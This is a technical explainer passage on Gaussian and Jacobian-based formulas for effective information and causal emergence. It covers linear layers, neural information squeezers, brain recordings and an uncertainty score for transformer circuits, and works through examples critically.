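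h = ½ ln((2πe)ᵐ det C)

where C is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each number and how far each pair varies together. Its determinant, det C, grows with the volume over which the values spread. The derivation has four steps:

1. For someone who doesn't know x, both the inputs and the noise make y vary, so its covariance matrix is σₓ²JJᵀ + σ_ε²I. Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix.
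2. For someone who knows x, only the noise varies, and the covariance matrix is σ_ε²I.
3. Subtracting the two entropies cancels the factor (2πe)ᵐ and leaves ½ ln det(I + αJJᵀ).
4. Swapping J and Jᵀ doesn't change this determinant, so

I(x; y) = ½ ln det(I + αJᵀJ)

For example, the Jacobian J of the product and the sum at a = 2 and b = 3 has rows (3, 2) and (1, 1), so JᵀJ has rows (10, 7) and (7, 5). At α = 1, the determinant of I + JᵀJ is 11 × 6 − 7 × 7 = 17, and the mutual information is ½ ln 17 ≈ 1.42 nats.

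The singular values of J, written sᵢ, are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. In terms of these, the formula becomes a sum:

I(x; y) = ½ Σ ln(1 + αsᵢ²)

The layer therefore transmits as much as a set of separate connections with weights sᵢ. In the example, the squared singular values are 14.93 and 0.07, which contribute 1.38 and 0.03 nats. Nearly all the information travels along one direction because both outputs rise with both inputs.

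The formula also handles negative weights, which were a problem for the graph formula. At α = 1, a layer with outputs a and b and one with outputs −a and −b both have an EI of 0.69 nats. A layer with outputs a + b and a − b has 1.10 nats, while one with outputs a − b and b − a, which loses information, has only 0.80. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the calculation takes a few billion arithmetic operations, or about a second on an ordinary computer.

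### Two readings of maximum entropy

The maximum-entropy distribution is Gaussian if the variance is fixed and uniform if the range is fixed. The formula therefore gives the exact EI for a linear layer with Gaussian noise if "maximum entropy" means maximum entropy at a fixed variance.

Uniform and Gaussian interventions with the same variance give similar results. The uniform distribution has ½ ln(πe/6) ≈ 0.18 nats less entropy, so in an invertible layer with very little noise, uniform interventions give about 0.18 nats less effective information per input. The size of the interventions matters much more, since making their standard deviation ten times larger adds about 2.3 nats per input.

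Whether the inputs have equal variance also depends on their units, and activations in a neural network have no natural units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 does not change the function the network computes. But the formula then gives the next layer a lower EI at the same α, because an intervention of the same size on that unit has a thousandth of its former effect.

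### Total gain and overlap

Two example layers each have two inputs and two outputs. The first copies each input to its own output, so its singular values are 1 and 1. In the second, both outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Raising one input while lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the outputs, so the singular values are √2 and 0. The squared singular values add up to 2 in both layers, so both have the same total gain. The table gives their EI in nats.

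| Noise scale α | Separate outputs | Identical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00990 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 2.65 |

When α is small, ln(1 + αs²) is close to αs², so EI is approximately α/2 times the total gain, regardless of how the gain is divided among directions. When α is large, each nonzero singular value contributes about ½ ln α, and the number of independent directions matters most. Overlap between outputs, the linear counterpart of degeneracy, therefore lowers EI noticeably only when noise is low. When noise is high, measuring the same quantity twice is nearly as useful as measuring two different quantities, because averaging the two measurements reduces the noise.

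The choice of α can change which of two layers has the higher EI. At α = 1, a layer with singular values 3 and 0 has an EI of 1.15 nats, compared with 0.69 for a layer with singular values 1 and 1. At α = 100, the first layer has 3.40 nats and the second has 4.62. The two are equal at α = 7. For a network that runs without noise, nothing in the network determines whether α should be above or below 7.

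Equal variance in every direction doesn't maximise mutual information. In the layer with identical outputs, an experimenter could put all the variance into the one direction that has an effect. At α = 1, with the same total variance, this raises the mutual information from 0.55 to 0.80 nats, the channel capacity for that total variance. EI is lower because its interventions also vary the input in the direction that has no effect.

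### The first linear examples

Researchers used Gaussian formulas for EI from the start. To measure how one part of a network affects another, Tononi and Sporns injected noise with limited variance into the first part, so they used the fixed-variance reading. In their linear examples, a matrix of connection strengths determines the covariances, which determine EI.

Their networks are slightly more complicated than a single layer. A can also affect B through the rest of the network, so J has to contain A's total effect on B, including indirect paths. The noise that reaches B's units may also be correlated. If its covariance matrix is Σ, the formula becomes

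I(x; y) = ½ ln det(I + σₓ²JᵀΣ⁻¹J)

which reduces to the earlier version when every output has independent noise of the same variance.

In one example with eight units, Tononi and Sporns set the noise levels to c_p = 1 and c_i = 0.00001. In another, which they labelled as having a low signal-to-noise ratio, they raised c_i to 0.1. If c_p and c_i are the standard deviations of the injected noise and the network's own noise, α is 10¹⁰ in the first example and 100 in the second. Overlap would then lower EI considerably in both, unless the connections were very weak.

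We can check the formula against one of Tononi's examples from 2004. Units 1 to 4 form a chain in which each unit drives the next. The chain integrates 10 bits, which is the effective information across its weakest cut. A cut between units 2 and 3 crosses one connection, so ½ log₂(1 + αw²) = 10, where w is the connection's weight. This makes αw² about a million, and the signal's standard deviation about 1,000 times that of the noise. Tononi also found that the effective information from units 1 and 3 to units 2 and 4 was twice every other nonzero value. The formula gives the same result, because two separate connections of equal strength lead from the first pair to the second.

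In another experiment, Tononi and Sporns kept the total connection weight constant in a network of eight units and varied how widely each unit's connections spread. Integrated information was zero when the units were independent, highest for an intermediate spread, and low when the connections were broad. Broad connections give different units similar effects, as in the layer with identical outputs. The decline may also be partly due to a lower total gain, because dividing a weight of 1 into eight weights of 1/8 reduces the sum of the squared weights from 1 to 1/8.

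### Gaussian iterative systems

A linear layer with as many outputs as inputs can feed its outputs back into itself. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems*, study causal emergence in systems of this kind:

xₜ₊₁ = a₀ + Axₜ + εₜ

The vector a₀ is constant, A is an n × n matrix, and the noise εₜ is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. They use the fixed-range reading and set each of the n variables uniformly between −L/2 and L/2. Dividing EI by n gives the dimension-averaged effective information:

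EI/n = ln(L × pdet(AᵀΣ⁻¹A)^(1/2n) ÷ √(2πe))

The pseudodeterminant, pdet, is the product of the nonzero singular values. The matrix AᵀΣ⁻¹A is the same as in the formula for correlated noise, with A in place of J.

As an example, let A multiply one variable by 1 and another by 0.1, let each variable have independent noise of variance 1, and let L be 100. The pseudodeterminant is 0.01, and EI per dimension is 2.03 nats. Liu and colleagues split this into two terms:

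determinism = −ln(√(2πe) × det(Σ)^(1/2n)) = −1.42 nats

non-degeneracy = ln(L × pdet(AᵀΣ⁻¹A)^(1/2n) × det(Σ)^(1/2n)) = 3.45 nats

Determinism depends only on the noise. For an invertible A, non-degeneracy depends only on L and on how much A expands or shrinks the range of states. Unlike Hoel's coefficients, neither term is restricted to values between 0 and 1. Expressing the variables in units a thousand times smaller would lower determinism by 6.9 nats and raise non-degeneracy by the same amount, leaving EI unchanged.

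The formula is a low-noise approximation that ignores how noise blurs the edges of the output range. For a single variable with A = 1, L = 1 and a noise variance of 1, it gives −1.42 nats, although mutual information is never negative. The formula also fails when A has a singular value of zero. The pseudodeterminant leaves out the zero, but the formula still counts a full factor of L for that direction, as if it transmitted its input with a weight of 1. At L = 100 and a noise variance of 1, the formula gives about 6.7 nats in total for the layer with identical outputs and 6.4 for the layer with separate ones. Direct calculation gives only 3.7 nats for identical outputs.

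### Emergence from singular values

In this theory, a coarse description replaces the n variables with k combinations of them, y = Wx, where W is a k × n matrix. Liu and colleagues give the theoretical maximum gain in EI per dimension as

gain = (1/2k) Σ ln sᵢ (the k largest) − (1/2n) Σ ln sᵢ (all n)

where the sᵢ are now the singular values of AᵀΣ⁻¹A. L cancels out, which they consider an advantage, since L is an arbitrary choice with a large effect on EI itself.

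In the example with multipliers 1 and 0.1, the singular values are 1 and 0.01. Keeping only the first variable raises EI per dimension from 2.03 to 3.19 nats, a gain of 1.15 when calculated from the unrounded values. But total EI falls from 4.07 to 3.19 nats, because the coarse description has one dimension instead of two. The gain comes from dividing by the number of dimensions, much as dividing by log₂ n produced gains in effectiveness for Markov chains.

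The average logarithm of the k largest singular values is at least the average over all n, so the maximum gain is positive whenever the description leaves out a weaker direction. No k gives a larger maximum gain than k = 1, which keeps only the strongest direction, so k has to be chosen by some criterion other than maximising the gain.

The dispute over weights also applies to linear systems. The sum of two independent uniform variables is not uniform, because more combinations produce middling sums than extreme ones. The theory still sets a macroscopic variable uniformly over its own range, so the interventions at the two scales can be incompatible, as Aaronson objected for Markov chains.

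Searching for the best W can be slow and inaccurate, so Liu and colleagues extend a measure that does not require choosing a coarse description in advance. For a transition matrix, this measure is the average of the singular values above a cut-off minus the average of all the singular values, after each value is raised to a power. The four-state chain with three randomly moving states has the singular values 1, 1, 0 and 0. With a cut-off of zero, the averages are 1 and 0.5, so the measure is 0.5 for any exponent. The two nonzero values correspond to the chain's two macrostates.

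A continuous system has no table of states, but the same approach works with the overlap between the futures of two starting states. If the starting states differ by a vector d, the overlap is proportional to

exp(−¼ dᵀAᵀΣ⁻¹A d)

In the two-variable example, starting states two units apart in the first variable have an overlap of 0.37, relative to 1 for identical states. States two units apart in the second variable have an overlap of 0.99, so they can hardly be distinguished by looking at the next state.

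Liu and colleagues describe this in terms of reversibility. A system is nearly reversible if noise is low both when predicting the next state and when inferring the previous one. In the example, the forward noise has a variance of 1 for both variables. Inferring the previous state requires dividing the second variable by 0.1, which raises its noise variance to 100. They derive a positive correlation between emergence measured by reversibility and emergence measured by EI, and the conditions under which the two are equivalent. They also apply the method to a neural network that simulates an epidemic, although a nonlinear network has no single matrix A.

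### Recorded activity instead of interventions

These formulas all require the system's weights or the ability to set its inputs, but neuroscientists often have only recordings of activity. Tononi noted in 2004 that a similar theory could use ordinary mutual information and rely on the system's own variability instead of injected noise.

Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, developed such a measure. They argued that the existing measure was hard to apply to biological systems because the whole real line has no unique maximum-entropy distribution. Biological systems may also depend on states before the last one, and there are several ways to give such a history maximum entropy. Their measure avoids both problems by using the distribution of states that the system actually visits.

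If the recorded states are Gaussian, their covariances are enough:

I(X; Y) = ½ ln(det Σ(X) ÷ det Σ(X given Y))

Here Σ(X) is the covariance matrix of X, and Σ(X given Y) is the covariance that remains after the best linear prediction of X from Y. Barrett and Seth applied this to a system's present and past states. They kept the name "effective information" but used it for a different quantity, the mutual information for the whole system minus the sum for its two parts. For non-Gaussian data, they proposed a related measure based on the errors of linear predictions.

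The Gaussian formulas require little computation. According to *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, the size of the matrices grows as 2b for b variables, compared with 2ᵇ for the general measures. For 20 variables, that is 40 instead of about a million.

Barrett and Seth acknowledged that changing the distribution also changes what the measure means. A maximum entropy distribution describes what a system could do, while recorded states describe what it actually does. They also adapted the older measure to continuous systems by setting each unit's variance to its recorded value. In their simulations of small networks, the two approaches mostly gave similar values. This is partly expected, because both used variances from the recordings, so the comparison mainly tested the effect of ignoring correlations between units.

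### Two correlated inputs

Correlations between inputs can make the results very different, as they did when noise reached a layer only through earlier layers. Suppose y = x₁ + noise, so x₂ has no effect on y, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the recordings. Let each input have variance 3 and the noise variance 1, so x₁ carries ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit of information about y.

| | Inputs set independently | Recorded inputs |
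|---|---|---|
| Information from x₁ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information from x₂ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information from both together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both together minus the sum | 0 bits | −1 bit |

In the recordings, x₂ appears to matter as much as x₁. More data would not distinguish them, because they are perfectly correlated. If the correlation were slightly weaker, a long enough recording could show that x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is taken into account, but only if the recording included x₁.

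In this example, the recordings give the correct value for the information from both inputs together, but that isn't true in general. If y were x₁ − x₂ + noise, independent interventions would give 1.40 bits, while the recordings would give 0 because the recorded inputs always cancel. If y were x₁ + x₂ + noise, the interventions would still give 1.40 bits, but the recordings would give 1.85.

### Measures of emergence from recordings

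The last row of the table resembles a widely used measure of emergence, Ψ. It compares how well a feature of the whole system, V, predicts its own future with the sum of what the individual parts predict:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V later)

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence in this sense, which differs from Hoel's comparison of EI at two scales. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* that the sum counts shared information more than once. If 100 units all carry the same bit, Ψ subtracts it 100 times. Ψ can therefore be negative in large systems even when the whole carries information that no part has alone.

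Their correction adds the shared information back in stages. For n parts, the first stage adds n − 1 times the information that all of them share, and later stages correct for what smaller groups share. More stages make the estimate more accurate but require more computation. In the example with y = x₁ + noise, the first stage adds 1 bit to −1 and gives 0, the same value as with independent interventions. Sas and colleagues report that they detected emergence with the corrected measures in simulated flocks and real flocking data.

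The correction requires a definition of shared information, and researchers have proposed several. In their case studies, Sas and colleagues defined it as the smallest amount of information that any one part carries about the target. This can mistake equal amounts of information for the same information. If a layer copies two independent bits to separate outputs, each input carries 1 bit about the pair of outputs. That bit counts as shared under this definition, so the corrected measure gives 1 bit of joint information when there is none. Even with a better definition, the correction wouldn't show which input has an effect. Sas and colleagues caution that information measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms.

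In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) applied a related measure to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained agents on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with two types of network and two training algorithms per task. At 21 points during each of 240 training runs, they recorded the activity of 64 internal units over ten test episodes.

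They then processed the recordings as follows:

1. Transform each unit's values so that their distribution is approximately Gaussian.
2. Estimate the mutual information between every pair of units one time step apart.
3. Use these values to divide the units into two groups, and average the activity within each group.
4. Calculate how much the two groups together predict about the future that neither predicts alone.

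For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). The article omits the logarithm, presumably by mistake, since the printed version would never be positive. After the transformation, 29% of the units still failed a test for a Gaussian distribution. Even if all of them had passed, the formula could miss relationships between units. For example, if one unit equals another except for a random sign, both can be Gaussian with a correlation of 0. The formula then gives 0 nats, although each unit's value determines the other's magnitude.

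Averaging within groups also discards most of the detail. Two units that always move in opposite directions cancel out, however strongly they affect the rest of the network. The final figure therefore measures how two averages are related, not how all 64 units behave jointly.

Pigozzi and Levin found that emergence early in training predicted an agent's final reward better than several standard measures of neural activity, including entropy and ordinary mutual information. In most tasks, long-term changes in emergence also followed improvements in reward, but short-term changes did not. Emergence was almost unrelated to the standard measures. For any combination of task and measure, at most 6% of runs showed a significant correlation, and about 5% would by chance. A very noisy estimate would also be unrelated to other measures, but it would be unlikely to predict final reward.

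The measure may therefore help forecast how well an agent will learn. It is unclear whether emergence contributes to that success, because both could result from something else, such as favorable initial weights. Pigozzi and Levin propose intervening on emergence in future work. An experimenter could also set the networks' 64 units directly, which biological recordings don't allow, and compare the results with the recorded values.

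## Averaging the Jacobian over sampled inputs

The formula for linear layers needs only one matrix, but the slopes of a nonlinear network change with the input. An experimenter can still cover the whole range of interventions without counting joint states by computing the Jacobian at many inputs and averaging the results.

### A dimmer switch with errors

*Causal Geometry* (Chvykov and Hoel, 2020) extended EI to continuous variables with small noise. Its simplest example is a dimmer switch whose setting θ runs from 0 to 1 and produces a brightness f(θ), also between 0 and 1. The user's hand is imprecise, so the actual setting differs from the intended one by a Gaussian error with standard deviation δ. The brightness has its own Gaussian error with standard deviation ε.

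Where the slope of f is f′(θ), a brightness error of ε is equivalent to a setting error of ε/f′(θ). Combining the two errors and averaging over all settings gives

EI ≈ −½ ∫ ln[2πe((ε/f′(θ))² + δ²)] dθ

With both errors at 0.03, a straight profile, f(θ) = θ, has an EI of 1.74 nats. The profile f(θ) = θ² has about 1.42 nats, because changing a low setting hardly affects the brightness. Chvykov and Hoel showed that a straight profile is best when the endpoints are fixed. If the error grows in proportion to the brightness, as in human vision, the best profile is roughly exponential.

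The approximation requires errors that are small compared with the range and with the curvature of f, so that εf″ is much smaller than f′². For f = θ², εf″ and f′² are equal at a setting of about 0.12, so the formula is unreliable near the bottom of the range.

An on-off switch has an EI of at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Yuan and colleagues also note that a continuous control can exceed this when noise is low. When noise is higher, neighbouring settings become indistinguishable, and restricting the interventions to the two ends can raise EI. As in the four-state chain, this gain comes from changing the distribution of interventions.

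### Several variables at once

For d variables, Chvykov and Hoel replace the slope with two matrices. The first, g, measures how easily someone could distinguish neighbouring settings by their effects. If every effect has the same error ε, g is JᵀJ/ε². The second, h, measures how precisely the experimenter can set each variable, and equals I/δ² if every setting has the same error δ. Their geometric version of EI is

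EI_g = ln(V ÷ (2πe)^(d/2)) − average of ½ ln det(I + g⁻¹h)

V is the volume of the range of interventions, measured in units of the intervention error. The first term is the EI the system would have without noise in its effects, and the second is the information lost to that noise.

Their main example has two species of bacteria and two antibiotics, which determine how fast each species dies. The experimenter can measure only the total population, at three times. One model gives each species its own death rate, while a coarser model uses one rate for both. Making both kinds of error ten times larger lowers EI by 2.3 nats per variable, so the detailed model loses 4.6 nats and the coarse one 2.3. With large enough errors the coarse model has the higher EI, although nothing about the bacteria has changed. The best model also depends on when the measurements are taken. A shared rate works best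 for early measurements, separate rates for intermediate ones, and a model of how much the two rates differ for late ones.

EI_g can be negative, unlike exact EI, and the loss becomes infinite wherever J has a singular value of zero. Chvykov and Hoel still consider EI_g more practical for many continuous systems, because exact EI requires probability distributions over many dimensions. The loss at each point also shows where in the range a system transmits little information.

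### The Neural Information Squeezer

Chvykov and Hoel assume the errors are known, whereas *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* uses the prediction error of a trained network. Its method, NIS, trains a network to predict a system's next state from its current one, then treats each prediction as the centre of a Gaussian distribution. The variance of each output is its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values. NIS has no separate intervention error.

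The theorem behind the method concerns a network μ that turns n inputs, each between −L and L, into m outputs. L is large, and σᵢ² is the noise variance of output i. There are two cases:

(i) If det J is nonzero for at least one input, then

EI ≈ −½(m + m ln 2π + Σ ln σᵢ²) + n ln 2L + average of ln |det J|

where the average covers inputs drawn uniformly from the hypercube.

(ii) If det J is zero for every input, then EI ≈ 0.

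The theorem in the main text has σᵢ² in place of ln σᵢ², but the derivation requires the logarithm. Only square matrices have determinants, so the formula also requires m = n.

The formula's first term subtracts the entropy of the noise, and its second is the entropy of the inputs. The third accounts for stretching. If the network doubles the volume of a small region, the outputs spread over twice the space, which adds ln 2 nats. The paper derives the formula by replacing the network around each input with its linear approximation.

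For example, take y = x + noise, where the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The slope is 1 everywhere, so the average of ln |det J| is 0. The entropy of the noise is ½(1 + ln 2π + ln 0.01) ≈ −0.88 nats. If x lies between −1 and 1, EI is therefore 0.88 + ln 2 ≈ 1.58 nats. The table compares the formula with direct calculation for three ranges of x.

| Range of x | Formula | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
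| −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.73 nats | 0.14 nats |
| −1 to 1 | 1.58 nats | 1.67 nats |
| −10 to 10 | 3.88 nats | 3.89 nats |

Like the formula for Gaussian iterative systems, this one assumes low noise, so it fails when the noise is as large as the range. It is accurate for wide ranges, but its value grows without limit, by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in the range.

### Where the slopes vanish

The formula fails where the function is flat, because the slope there is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With inputs between −1 and 1 and the same noise as before, a ReLU unit has an EI of about 0.96 nats by direct calculation. Case (i) applies because the unit's slope is 1 for positive inputs, but its slope is 0 for negative ones, so half of the sampled inputs contribute minus infinity to the average. A leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs, which makes the average finite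 but still wrong. With that slope set to 0.01, the formula gives −0.73 nats, while the true value is almost the same as for the ordinary ReLU.

Case (ii) errs in the other direction because its proof treats a determinant of zero everywhere as if the network always gave the same output. The earlier layer with two identical outputs also has a determinant of zero, so the theorem gives 0, but direct calculation gave about 3.7 nats at a range of 100 and a noise variance of 1. If the outputs differed just enough to make the smaller singular value a millionth instead of zero, case (i) would apply and give about −7.1 nats.

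### Prediction error as noise

Estimating the noise from the prediction error means the experimenter doesn't have to choose a noise level. But this error combines randomness in the system, measurement error and flaws in the trained network. If further training reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.01 without changing the slopes, EI rises by 2.3 nats per output, although the system hasn't changed. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* reports that EI rose during training even in the original NIS, which is trained only to predict well. For a system without randomness or measurement error, a perfect model would have infinite EI.

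The error is also estimated from recorded data, whereas the interventions cover the entire hypercube. The network may be much less accurate in regions that the system seldom visits.

### Removing the range

NIS compares scales by subtracting the dimension-averaged EI of the detailed description from that of the coarse one. Each average contains ln 2L exactly once, so the ln 2L terms cancel.

Suppose two variables keep their values from one step to the next, apart from independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The coarse description is their mean, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.071. With L = 1, EI per dimension is 1.58 nats for the pair and 1.92 for the mean. With L = 10, the values are 3.88 and 4.23. The gain is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats in both cases. (The paper's formula for the difference omits the factor of ½ and would give 0.69.)

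This eliminates the influence of L in linear systems. In a nonlinear system, the average of ln |det J| can still depend on L, although the papers on NIS and its successor state that the influence is eliminated. If a coarse variable's next value is the tanh of its current one, the average is −0.31 nats for L = 1 and −8.70 for L = 10, because most inputs in the wider range lie where the curve is nearly flat. If the detailed description is linear, the gain would therefore fall by 8.4 nats when L increases from 1 to 10.

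The units of the coarse variable also matter. Dividing all its values by ten leaves its slope unchanged but reduces its prediction error by the same factor, so EI rises by 2.3 nats if L stays the same.

### Learning a coarse description

To find a coarse description without a transition matrix, NIS trains three components together for each candidate number of coarse variables, q:

1. An encoder transforms the p original variables with an invertible neural network and discards all but q of the results.
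2. A second network predicts the next values of those q variables.
3. A decoder fills the discarded places with random numbers and runs the encoder in reverse to predict all p original variables.

After training, the researchers choose the q with the largest gain in EI per dimension. In their first test, two sensors measured the position and velocity of a spring with equal and opposite errors. The gain peaked at two variables, and NIS recovered the true position and velocity, which an ordinary network with the same number of parameters failed to do. NIS also recovered Hoel's groupings for the eight-state chain with seven randomly moving states and for the four noisy gates from simulated data. In both cases, the gain peaked at one variable.

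As in the linear systems, a peak at a small number of variables results partly from dividing by that number. The paper proves that once the networks have trained well, the mutual information between successive coarse states is the same for every q, and argues that its theoretical results also apply to EI. Reducing q therefore raises the score until the predictions become noticeably worse.

### Maximising EI during training

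NIS measures EI only after training. Its successor, NIS+, also tries to maximise it. Under uniform interventions, the entropy of the current coarse state y is fixed, so

EI = constant − H(current y given the next state)

Raising EI therefore means making the current state easier to infer from the next one. NIS+ trains another network, g, to make this backward prediction, and adjusts the encoder to reduce the total

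Σ w‖yₜ − g(yₜ₊₁)‖ + λ‖predicted xₜ₊₁ − actual xₜ₊₁‖

The constant λ balances the backward error against the ordinary prediction error. The weights w simulate interventions that set the coarse states uniformly. If the system visits one region a tenth as often as another, each sample from the rarer region counts ten times as much. Reweighting can't supply information about regions the system never visited, and the method assumes that no unobserved variables influence the data.

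The researchers accept a coarse description only if its average absolute prediction error is below 0.3 standard deviations of the data. They present this limit as an answer to Eberhardt and Lee's objections about ambiguous macrostates and the order of merging and skipping time steps. The limit rules out descriptions that predict badly, but states grouped together could still behave somewhat differently.

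The first test of NIS+ used a standard epidemic model, with the proportions of healthy and infected people turned into four noisy measurements. NIS+ predicted ten steps ahead more accurately than NIS and the other networks tested, even when the training data omitted all cases with a third or less of the population still healthy. It found causal emergence at noise levels up to 0.01, above which the prediction error exceeded the limit.

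In a simulation of 16 flocking birds, each with a position and a velocity, NIS+ started from 64 variables. The birds formed two groups that turned in different ways. The gain in EI per dimension was highest with eight coarse variables, four depending mainly on one group and four on the other. Adding measurement noise increased the gain, while adding random turns to the birds' flight reduced it. The researchers concluded that coarse descriptions can remove measurement noise but not randomness in the dynamics. Hoel's four-state chain is a counterexample to the general claim, since merging three of its states removes randomness in the chain's own dynamics.

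### Brain recordings

The researchers also applied NIS+ to brain scans of people watching the same film clip. They reduced about 140,000 measurements per scan to 100 brain areas, trained on 800 people and tested on 30. The gain in EI was largest with a single coarse variable, which depended most on visual areas. In scans of 50 people at rest, the gain was largest with seven variables.

The researchers concluded that one number at each moment can represent the activity of the different areas during the film. But over longer periods, predictions with 27 variables deteriorated more slowly than those with one, even though 27 variables gave a negative gain. The researchers suspected overfitting, which is puzzling because the predictions were for the 30 people left out of training, and overfitting should make those predictions worse.

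In *Causal Emergence of Consciousness through Learned Multiscale Neural Dynamics in Mice*, Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025) imaged the upper surface of the cortex in five mice at nearly single-cell resolution. They recorded 100 seconds while the mice were awake, 600 under anaesthesia and 800 during recovery. Before modelling, they grouped the neurons by location into 32 clusters, so the finest description in the analysis is much coarser than single cells. They then compared descriptions with 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 variables.

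The gain over 32 variables was again largest for a single variable, which the paper calls the "conscious variable". This gain was highest when the mice were awake and lowest under either of two anaesthetics. Doubling the number of clusters left this pattern unchanged. Shuffling the recordings in time lowered the single variable's EI, and a simulated random walk had the lowest EI. These controls suggest that dividing by the number of variables does not explain the whole result.

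Wang and colleagues also calculated how evenly the gains were spread over the scales, using Hoel's emergent complexity:

| Comparison | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and anaesthetised | 4.81 | 0.009 |
| Recovering and anaesthetised | 3.42 | 0.027 |
| Awake and recovering | 1.46 | 0.22 |

After a standard (Bonferroni) correction for making three comparisons, only the first would remain significant at the 5% level.

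The differences are also hard to interpret because EI depends on prediction error. A larger gain in waking mice could mean that their brains have stronger large-scale causal relationships, or that the model fits their coarse variable better. Nobody set the neurons' activity, so the interventions exist only within the trained model. Wang and colleagues caution that the learned variables do not correspond to physical entities in the brain.

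### What the method still costs

Averaging Jacobians avoids the exponential growth of counting, but it still takes a lot of computation for wide layers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, one Jacobian generally requires about 1,000 Jacobian-vector products, each of which gives the effect of one small input change on all the outputs. Computing the determinant takes roughly another 0.7 billion arithmetic operations. Averaging over 1,000 sampled inputs therefore takes about a million products, plus about 700 billion operations for the determinants.

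Random sampling also covers a large hypercube very unevenly. In 100 dimensions, only about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of the volume lies within L/2 of the centre along every axis. If the recorded states cluster there, almost every sampled Jacobian is taken in a region where the network had no training data.

Training the model requires further computation. NIS needs a separate model for each number of coarse variables, although a later version of NIS+ trains several scales together. NIS+ trains for at least 30,000 passes and has to re-estimate the distribution of coarse states every 1,000 passes. In the brain study, coarse states with more than ten variables had to be compressed before their distribution was estimated. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* warns that too little data can lead to false conclusions about emergence.

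A researcher studying a trained transformer already has the function and doesn't need to learn it from recordings. But the hidden layers have no correct values to measure a prediction error against, so the researcher again has to assume a noise level, whether the Jacobian comes from thousands of sampled inputs or from one.

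## A single-pass score for transformer circuits

In September 2025, Anatoly Krasnovsky, a researcher at Innopolis University in Russia, proposed a way to apply the Gaussian formula inside a transformer. He named it the Effective-Information Consistency Score (EICS) in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*. Researchers calculate the score for a known circuit, using the slopes and activations from one forward pass, to try to tell whether the circuit is working coherently on the current input.

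One well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, helps the model continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers can test how well such a circuit works on average, but that doesn't show whether it is working normally on a given sentence. Krasnovsky suggests that a coherent circuit is likely to be trustworthy. If so, the score could flag unreliable answers.

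### An earlier framework

The score grew out of a framework for systems such as cloud services and power grids. Krasnovsky (2025), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Causal Emergence for Resilience Analysis in Distributed Systems*, represented a system as a graph with components as nodes. An analyst sets some components to chosen states, for example by taking a server offline, and simulates the consequences. The analyst estimates EI from these simulations, merges a group of components into one node, repeats the measurement, and calculates

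causal resilience index = EI(macro) − EI(micro)

This is Hoel's original measure of causal emergence. Krasnovsky interprets a positive value as a sign of a resilient group.

The framework was purely theoretical, and some of it needs more work. For example, one suggested rule for choosing the group is to maximise the total EI between pairs of its members. EI is never negative, so adding a component can't lower the total, and no group can have a higher total than the whole system.

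Krasnovsky called the exponential number of interventions a major challenge because each one needs its own simulation. He suggested sampling or clustering the components, or training a neural network to estimate EI. For transformers, he replaced the simulations with a formula.

### Three simplifications

Krasnovsky's first simplification is to consider only small Gaussian disturbances around the values a variable has in the current forward pass, rather than its whole range. The disturbances are isotropic, meaning that they have the same variance in every direction. Their distribution has maximum entropy for its total variance.

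Next, he replaces each component's function with its Jacobian. If a component computes f and its current input is a, a small disturbance d changes the output to approximately

f(a + d) ≈ f(a) + Jd

The first term, f(a), is the same for every disturbance, so only J determines how much the output reveals about d.

The last simplification concerns noise. To keep the mutual information finite, Krasnovsky assumes Gaussian noise on the outputs, with a noise scale of α, the ratio of the disturbance variance to the noise variance. The formula for linear layers then gives the Gaussian proxy:

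EI_α(J) = ½ ln det(I + αJᵀJ)

The proxy is the EI of a hypothetical linear component that has the same slopes as the real one at this point, with the assumed noise added. Calculating it doesn't require perturbing the network.

The formula does not include the absolute size of the disturbances, because α is a ratio. Disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.01 and noise of 0.001 give an α of 100, and so do disturbances of 10 and noise of 1. The proxy is identical in both cases, even though the linear approximation may be excellent in the first and useless in the second. To check the approximation, a researcher has to choose an actual size for the disturbances.

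### The sampled estimate at one point

The proxy is closely related to the Neural Information Squeezer's formula, which averages ln |det J| over inputs from a large hypercube. If J is an invertible n × n matrix with singular values sᵢ, the determinant in the proxy is the product of the factors 1 + αsᵢ². When α is large, the 1 hardly matters, so the product approaches αⁿ(det J)². Taking half the logarithm gives

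EI_α(J) → (n/2) ln α + ln |det J|

The first term serves the same purpose as the Squeezer's terms for the range of interventions and the noise. The second is the Squeezer's Jacobian term, evaluated at one input instead of averaged over many.

The function that returns the product and sum of two numbers shows how quickly the two expressions converge. At a = 2 and b = 3, its Jacobian has rows (3, 2) and (1, 1) and determinant 1, so the limit is ln α.

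| Noise scale α | Gaussian proxy | Large-α limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 nats | −4.61 nats |
| 1 | 1.42 nats | 0 nats |
| 100 | 4.68 nats | 4.61 nats |
| 10,000 | 9.21 nats | 9.21 nats |

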